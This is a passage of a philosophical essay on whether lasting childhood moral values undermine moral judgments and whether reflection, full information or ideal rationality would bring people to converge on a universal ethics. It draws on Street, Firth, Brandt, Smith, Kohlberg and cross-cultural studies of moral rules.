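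In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies that some origins cast doubt on a belief even if no one would dispute it. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it without first looking for someone who disagrees. A dictator who brainwashed an entire population would leave no dissenters, but the citizens would have good reason to distrust their beliefs if they found out. Vavova treats disagreement and suspicious origins as two kinds of evidence that one has made a mistake.

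The hypnotist example shows that White's conclusion is too general. But an ordinary upbringing differs from hypnosis, and parents teach children many true things. Usually a person begins to suspect her upbringing only when she learns that equally careful parents taught their children the opposite. In such cases, White is right that most of her reason for doubt comes from the disagreement.

Some upbringings give people reason to doubt the beliefs they were taught. *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson, 2016) gives examples of indoctrination that include discouraging questions, treating belief as a test of loyalty, teaching children to distrust critics, attaching shame to doubt, and endless repetition. DiPaolo and Simpson argue that these methods produce mostly false beliefs, and that even believers should admit this. A Christian who thinks that indoctrination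 produces more atheists and followers of other religions than Christians must conclude that it usually produces false beliefs. If she discovers that she learned her own faith this way, she should become less confident in it.

This reasoning works for doctrines that contradict one another, since at most one of them can be true, but it works much less well for rules that many rival communities share. A strict Catholic school and a strict communist youth group may both teach children not to steal from their friends, and the conflict between their other doctrines doesn't count against that rule.

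Early moral teaching also isn't suspect just because it comes without reasons. DiPaolo and Simpson say that a parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her, because she is too young to understand an explanation. The same could be true of telling her not to hit her brother. Their test is whether the teaching later stops her from thinking critically about the rule.

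### Does the argument prove too much?

Accidents of birth and education influence nearly everything people believe, including philosophical theories and opinions about plays. If every such influence made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. The argument may also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about its second premise, that you need better grounds than your opponents, and where they studied may partly explain which of them accept it. If so, those who accept the premise have no right to do so by its own standard.

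This doesn't fully answer Cohen, because someone who finds all three premises convincing still has to say which one is false. Vavova keeps the worry but limits its scope. On her view, people should become less confident only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. For the reason to be independent, they must set aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it when judging how likely they are to be wrong.

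She illustrates this with an invented experiment. You read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps elderly patients. Afterwards, the researchers tell you that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and that you were lucky to be in the other half, because that relies on the belief in question. A researcher who ran the experiment has no such reason to doubt her own reading of the data. Somebody may have manipulated her too, but she has no evidence of it, whereas you have a 50 per cent chance of having been misled.

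The same reasoning applies to some inherited moral judgments. Suppose two communities are equally good at moral reasoning but teach opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Only one can be right, so someone raised in either community who sets her own answer aside has no more than an even chance that her community is right. If neither community can point to a relevant mistake by the other, she should be much less sure of her answer than she probably is. Judgments that every known community teaches don't face this problem, because no known community teaches the opposite. On this account, the argument from upbringing counts far more against contested judgments than against shared ones, such as the condemnation of unprovoked harm.

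Some philosophers respond by denying that two people with the same evidence must reach the same conclusion, since jurors can disagree about a difficult case without any of them being irrational. If they are right, Cohen's twins may both be reasonable. But this helps little with reflective equilibrium, at least for philosophers who use it to find out what is right. They need judgments that are likely to be true, and contradictory judgments can't both be true, even if both are reasonable.

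### What later reflection can repair

Most people learn their first moral rules before they can assess them, but can reconsider them later. Sher mentions children who learn arithmetic by heart. They would have memorised a false multiplication table just as readily, but their teachers chose the true one because there are good reasons to accept it. The children can later check the table by counting, and after that it no longer matters that they learned it by rote.

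Moral rules are harder to check. Crain's two boys, who learned opposite rules about hitting someone who insults them, each came to defend his rule by appealing to the needs of society. Reflection only gave each of them a better argument for what he already believed. Cohen considered a similar defence of inherited beliefs, that people know the best case for the view they grew up with. He rejected it because people with the opposing view know an equally good case for it.

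Reflection is more convincing when it could have led someone to reject what they were taught. If a woman whose parents taught her as a child that gay sex is wrong changes her mind, that teaching can't explain her new judgment. Her friends or the politics of the time might, as they may have at Bennington. Some of her reasons could also come from another part of her upbringing, such as what she learned about fairness.

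Agreement after reflection among people with very different upbringings would be better evidence, since no single upbringing could explain it. Whether they would agree is a separate question. Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning that a belief has a doubtful origin justifies looking into it further but not abandoning it. Many inherited moral judgments seem to be of this kind. Someone who holds such a judgment could read its best opponents or talk to people who grew up with a different view, and then see whether she still holds it.

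### Street's evolutionary argument

Agreement protects a judgment from the argument from upbringing, but not from the philosopher Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which concerns influences on the whole species. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children and returned favours, which helps to explain why humans nearly everywhere think they have special duties to their children. If humans had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, males might often have felt that they ought to kill offspring that were not their own.

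Her target is moral realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. She argues that realists have two ways to explain how evolution relates to these truths, and that neither works:

- If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had led humans to the right judgments.
- If natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, realists must explain why grasping them helped people to survive. A simpler explanation is available. Parents who feel bound to protect their children have more surviving descendants, whether or not any such duty exists.

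The second explanation works much better for ordinary perception than for moral judgment. An animal that sees a cliff where there is one is less likely to fall off it, so we can't explain why accurate sight evolved without referring to real cliffs. Street, however, can explain why parents feel duties to their children without assuming that those duties are real.

Vavova points out that this kind of worry doesn't depend on anyone disagreeing. Evolution might have stopped at slugs, and then nobody would have existed to hold a different morality. The evolutionary argument is therefore hard to explain on the view that origins matter only because they reveal disagreement.

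Street's evolutionary argument also applies to judgments that an argument about upbringing can't explain. If infants prefer helpers from the first days of life, their parents are very unlikely to have taught them to. Natural selection would be the most likely source of the preference, since people who could pick out good partners would have had an advantage. On Street's argument, then, the preference wouldn't be a secure starting point for a universal ethics just because it was innate. Street also doesn't think reflection can easily correct the influence of evolution, because people assess one moral judgment by relying on others, which evolution has influenced too.

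The philosopher David Enoch defended realism in 2010 by arguing that if survival is at least somewhat good, selection for survival will have pushed people's judgments roughly towards the truth, with no coincidence needed. Critics object that this assumes a moral claim that evolution would have led us to believe anyway, much like the participant in Vavova's experiment who insists that pet therapy works. But if people must set aside every moral belief at once, they cannot tell what the moral truth would be, and so cannot tell that evolution has probably led them away from it. How much the evolutionary argument damages realism depends on which moral beliefs, if any, realists may use to answer it.

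Street concluded that realism is false, not that people should stop making moral judgments. In her view, moral truths depend on what people value, so there are no independent truths for evolution to have led people away from. A person could then sensibly work out what they ought to do by testing their own judgments against each other. But people who began with different values might reach different answers, and each could be correct for the person who reached it.

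## Would moral judgments converge under better conditions?

Street's view leaves open whether people who start with different values would agree if they thought long and well enough. Several philosophers have hoped they would, and have looked for a universal ethics in what people would judge if they knew more and reasoned better. Their proposals would improve people in different ways, so lasting childhood values are a bigger problem for some proposals than for others.

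### An observer who knows everything

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience, has no personal stake, is free of passions such as jealousy, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

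The philosopher Jason Kawall explains that, on this kind of theory, acts are right because the observer would approve of them. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can also explain how people really disagree about morality. Someone who condemns an act and someone who defends it make opposite claims about how the same observer would react.

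Firth's theory works only if all ideal observers would react alike. Suppose a woman from Bhubaneswar and a woman from Chicago both became ideal observers. Full knowledge might end their dispute about widows who eat fish, but perhaps not one about a family that eats its dead dog. Ideal observers are otherwise normal, so they presumably had childhoods. If the values they learned then last, two observers could know all the same facts and still react differently. The theory therefore requires that people everywhere share the relevant values, or that full knowledge would change the values they don't share.

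### Desires that survive the facts

Richard Brandt proposed a direct way to remove bad effects of childhood. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant facts, while nobody tries to influence her with praise, blame or rewards. Desires that came from faulty conditioning should then fade. *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, a critical reply to Brandt, mentions two examples of such conditioning: learning from untypical events, and extending a reaction to too many things.

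A boy might grow up wanting to keep all foreigners out because one robbed his family. If he kept bringing to mind how rarely foreigners rob anyone, the wish might weaken, much as a fear of dogs can weaken after many meetings with friendly ones. But a girl who learned not to hit because hitting hurts people would probably keep her aversion, since the facts support it.

On Brandt's account, holding a value from the age of six to sixty doesn't count in its favour, because the person may never have faced the facts that would weaken it. Nor does having learned it from her parents count against it. The test is whether the value would survive Brandt's therapy, and panel studies can't show that because nobody in them has gone through anything like it. A similar objection in the critical reply is that no one knows for certain which desires are rational in this sense.

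*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Brandt's theory, distinguishes two readings of his test. On the first, any desire that survives the test is rational, whatever the reason it survives, so a hatred learned so early and thoroughly that no fact could change it would be rational. On the second, surviving the test only shows that a desire was already rational, and Brandt would have to explain what made it rational.

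Brandt also argued that people who had gone through the therapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, they would choose it mainly because they were benevolent to begin with. If so, the therapy would not bring everyone to the same code. Eisenberg's small study suggests that differences in sympathy can last from nursery school into adulthood. So a sympathetic child and an unsympathetic one might later learn all the same facts and still choose different codes.

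### Agreement among the fully rational

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has a reason to do something only if fully rational people would all want it done in her circumstances. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) describes the problem he wanted to solve. Moral statements seem to be objective and also seem to motivate people, yet what motivates people depends on their desires, which differ.

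Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out Smith's conditions for being fully rational. Fully rational people have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and they deliberate correctly. They imagine their options properly, are not depressed or apathetic, and try to make their desires fit together into a justified whole.

Smith doesn't expect fully rational people to all like the same drinks. A man who prefers beer can agree that he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar if he preferred wine, so tastes can count as part of a person's circumstances. But someone who opposes cruelty doesn't think it would be fine for him to be cruel if he came to enjoy it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard calls such moral convictions ideals. Sobel points out that, to converge, fully rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which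 are ideals, and then share the same ideals. Those ideals include personal ones, such as always dressing fashionably, that people don't think others must share.

Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines an apparent tension between Smith's demand for agreement and his acceptance that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. Smith can reply that if all parents want to look after their own children, they want the same thing in the relevant sense. But they would also have to agree on how much more parents should do for their own children than for other people's.

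Sobel objects that Smith's claim is too strong, because it implies that if rational people failed to agree, nobody would have a reason to do anything, even to avoid pain. He suggests that Smith could instead say that people have reasons only where all rational people agree, but he rejects this weaker claim too. He thinks liking chocolate ice cream is enough to give him a reason to choose it, whatever anyone else would want.

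Smith was optimistic about agreement because moral argument has often produced it, even in disputes that once looked hopeless. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis and questions whether past agreement came about rationally. Sobel answers that many successful arguments contained mistakes, relied on religious authority, or were addressed to people who were in no position to object. Others succeeded among people who already shared much of their moral education. Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. The change in American opinion on same-sex marriage is not such a case, because it happened within one country and researchers could trace only part of it to particular causes.

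If childhood values differ and last, that is some, but not strong, evidence against Smith's optimism about convergence, since ordinary adults are far from fully rational. If they are shared and last, that helps him less than one might expect because, as Sobel notes, he needs agreement among all possible rational agents, not only among actual humans.

In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concludes that his book was wrong about what makes people's basic desires open to criticism, and looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. On a view he developed after the book, an ideal agent would want to help people use their capacities to learn about the world and achieve their aims, and would not want to interfere. This would give everyone common ground that didn't depend on upbringing. But in *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) arrives at two moral principles that must be weighed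 against each other, so people who accepted both might still disagree about particular acts.

### From is to ought

Kohlberg based his theory on how people develop rather than on imagined perfection. Lapsley writes that Kohlberg saw the theory as a response to the Holocaust and to social scientists who lacked the resources to oppose genocidal ideologies. He wanted to show that some forms of moral thinking are better than others. In his 1971 paper *From Is to Ought*, he argued that people move to a later stage because it can resolve conflicts that the earlier one can't.

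At stage 3, for instance, someone may argue that a good husband would steal the drug to save his wife. But the druggist may be a good husband too, with a family to feed. At stage 4, laws that apply to both men can settle their dispute, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with an unjust law. Someone at stage 5 can appeal to rights that any good society should protect. Kohlberg expected people at stage 6 to agree, because each would look for a solution that was acceptable from everyone's position.

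One objection is that people may develop in a fixed order without getting better, just as eyesight changes predictably with age. Kohlberg and Power accept in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage* that psychology alone can't show whether later stages are better. They think philosophers must first work out what moral development is, and empirical findings can then confirm or revise the philosophers' assumptions. The order of the stages would then give some support to Kohlberg's standard, but he would still need a philosophical argument that the later stages are better.

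Kohlberg's proposal requires children's moral reasoning to change, and in his study it did. But he hoped for agreement mainly at stage 6, which hardly anyone reached. People at the lower stages can still disagree about the Heinz dilemma or keep defending opposite rules they learned as children.

### If people don't agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where these wishes strongly agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the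 AI would consult a programmer or shut down. Lasting differences in childhood values would therefore limit what the AI would do, unless growing up further together removed them.

The table shows what four possible findings about childhood values would mean for a universal ethics.

| Childhood values | What this would suggest | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Last and are shared | People everywhere could start reflecting from common ground | Everyone may share the same mistake |
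| Last and differ between societies | Reflection would probably leave some disagreements unresolved | Some of the disagreements may be about facts |
| Change towards agreement | Later judgments may be a better guide than earlier ones | People may have agreed because of pressure or imitation |
| Change without agreement | Growing older does not lead people to one ethics | Better-informed people might change differently |

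Different findings could be true of different values. Someone might keep both a shared conviction that hurting people for fun is wrong and a local rule about what widows may eat, but change her mind several times about euthanasia.

The doubts in the last column also limit what ordinary lives can show about ideal conditions. The Bennington graduates may have kept their views partly because few people around them disagreed. With full information, people might quickly give up a view they had held for fifty years among friends, or keep one they now abandon under social pressure.

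### Two people who reflect well

The main objection to all these proposals is that the moral views people end up with may depend on the views they start with. Farah and Joel, two invented people, know the same facts and reason equally well. They rate their confidence in three claims from 0 to 10.

| Claim | Farah | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| One must save as many lives as possible, whoever the people are | 7 | 8 |
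| A father may save his daughter from a fire instead of two other children | 5 | 4 |
| Parents may buy piano lessons with money that could save a stranger's child | 4 | 3 |

The first claim conflicts with the other two, so Farah and Joel can't keep all three. Suppose each keeps the side with the higher total. Farah has 9 points for the two claims about parents and 7 for the rule about saving the most lives, so she gives up the rule. Joel has 7 points for the claims about parents and 8 for the rule, so he keeps the rule and concludes that the father must let his daughter die. They ranked the claims in the same order and differed by only one point on each. They could have reached opposite conclusions just because Farah's parents talked a little more about family than Joel's did.

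The order in which people consider the cases can also affect their conclusions. Suppose Farah thinks about the fire first and compares only the two claims involved. She keeps the rule, 7 to 5, and gives up the claim about the father. Later she considers the piano lessons and keeps the rule again, 7 to 4. She now agrees with Joel, although she started with the same ratings as before.

One reply is that Farah should go back and weigh everything together. In this example, that would remove the effect of order, but she would still disagree with Joel, who also weighed everything together.

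In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more extreme version of the problem for reflective equilibrium. They imagined someone who starts out convinced that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could adjust his other beliefs to fit this one and end up with a coherent but monstrous view. If the answer is that he should have started from more reasonable judgments, then reaching a reasonable view depends largely on the starting judgments rather than the method.

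Hardly anyone starts there. Children in very different societies condemn unprovoked harm, and this may be enough to keep reflective people from reaching such a view. But sharing that judgment would not make Farah and Joel agree, because both want to save children and disagree only about which ones should come first.

### Comparing different lives

Full information may not be possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that it is unworkable to define a good life by what a fully informed person would prefer. His argument is about what is good for one person, but a moral judge who has to know what other people's lives are like from the inside faces the same problem.

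*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes two ways someone might gain this knowledge. The first is to live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if she has already been an atheist in a big city, she can't find out what it is like to be a villager who has never met anyone without faith. The second is to forget each life before starting the next, and recall them all at the end. She would then remember approving of the city life when she was an atheist and of the village life when she was a believer, and would still need a point of view from which to choose between them.

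The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no such point of view may exist. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of indifference changes one's tastes, unlike choosing between two ice creams. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. One could similarly argue that an adviser who had absorbed every upbringing equally would be free of any one upbringing's bias but might have no values left to judge with.

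Rosati also doubted that people have any reason to care what such an adviser wants. Someone without empathy may not care that she would be kinder if she had it.

Philosophers have offered several replies:

- Norlin notes that Rosati has not shown an ideal adviser to be impossible. One could also ask only for the information a person is capable of taking in, which would keep the adviser more like her.
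- Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts people's ideals about who they want to be as part of what motivates them. A woman who wishes she were kinder then has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself.
- Anton Tupa (2006) denies that one has to adopt a life's point of view to assess it, since knowing what something feels like need not settle how good it is.
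- Stephen Campbell (2006) suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do in ordinary decisions.

These replies make it more plausible that one person could judge well between different lives, but they give less support to the idea that everyone would judge alike. Norlin's suggestion may even make agreement harder, because an adviser who stays similar to the actual woman is still shaped by her upbringing.

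One commenter on Gwern's summary would accept that two lives are incomparable if some informed versions of a person recommend one and some recommend the other. A universal ethics could likewise contain only the judgments on which informed people agree. Farah and Joel might then accept a rule against hurting children for fun, but this ethics would contain no judgment about what the father at the fire should do.

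### Rules found in sixty societies

Anthropologists can at least check how much moral agreement already exists. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of behaviour that lets them all do better by working together. Oliver Curry's summary, *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, lists the rules: love your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to authority, be fair, and respect others' property.

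The team searched over 600,000 words of ethnographers' writing about ethics in 60 societies and found 962 judgments of the seven kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from an island in Micronesia where people admired open theft because it took courage, so even there people were putting one of the seven rules above another. Most of the rules appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

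The study did not find every rule in every society, but ethnographers may not have mentioned some of them. It also can't show that people agree about everything else, since a society could accept all seven rules and add another, such as a rule against widows eating fish.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the research to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They listed words connected with each rule and had a program count them in ethnographers' accounts. Again they found most of the rules in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. The program's results matched the earlier hand coding well enough for the team to consider the method valid. But word counts are better at showing that people in a society discuss courage or property in moral terms than at showing exactly what they think about them.

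### How much family counts

Suppose a customs officer catches her brother smuggling. In one society people think she should let him go, and in another they think she should report him. People in both believe that helping family is good and that officials should be fair. A researcher who asked about each rule separately would find complete agreement and miss the disagreement about which rule comes first.

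Sobel makes a similar point about desires. Two people who both want to listen to music agree about less than two people who both want to hear the same album played loudly. Almost any two people agree on something if it is described vaguely enough, but that agreement won't settle many disputes. "Help your family" is vague in this way because it doesn't specify who belongs to the family, how much to help them, or who may be made worse off to help them.

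Societies do seem to differ in such priorities. In ratings cited in the supplement to the study by Curry and colleagues, people's loyalty to their local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but their loyalty to the wider society was at least moderate in only 60 of 84. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist moral values were more prominent in the stories of groups that traded more with other communities and used money. He also compared neighbouring groups and found tentative evidence that trade was partly responsible.

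Individuals also change their priorities without giving up a rule. Over four years, the Harvard students in Bollich's study came to favour their friends more, but they may still have believed in fair exams and honest reviews. A value can therefore be universal and last a lifetime even if people disagree with one another, and with their younger selves, about what to do when it conflicts with another value.

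### Why agreement is not enough

Even complete agreement would not show that a rule was right. Sobel remarks that people can't make themselves right by killing dissenters. Peaceful causes of agreement raise the same problem. If Enke is right that trade encourages universalist values, and every society came to depend on trade, everyone might adopt those values without anyone having found a better argument for them.

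Shared rules can also serve bad ends. A gang of raiders may love their families, share the loot fairly, fight bravely and obey their leader. Rules that help people cooperate within a group need not protect anyone outside it. Teehan and diCarlo write in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought evolutionary research could at most explain how moral values arose, not whether they are valid. Curry's theory may explain why people everywhere admire deference to authority, but it doesn't show whether a soldier should obey an order to shoot prisoners.

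Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. If ten newspapers print the same story, a reader learns much more if each sent its own reporter than if all copied one agency. If societies each inherited their moral rules from the same evolutionary past, as Street suggests, their agreement is weaker evidence, more like that of newspapers that copied the same agency.

Firth could reply that he never relied on actual agreement. On his theory, an ideal observer's approval makes an act right, so there is no further truth for the observer to miss. David Enoch (2005) questioned why the observer should then have to be ideal. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's reactions make acts right, it is unclear why informed and impartial reactions should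 count for more than the ones people already have.

A supporter of Firth or Brandt could answer that people themselves don't want their judgments to rest on mistakes. A man who condemns his neighbour for a theft usually wants to know if somebody else committed it. That is a good reason to correct his factual errors, but a weaker one to correct the values he learned as a child, because he may not regard those as mistakes.
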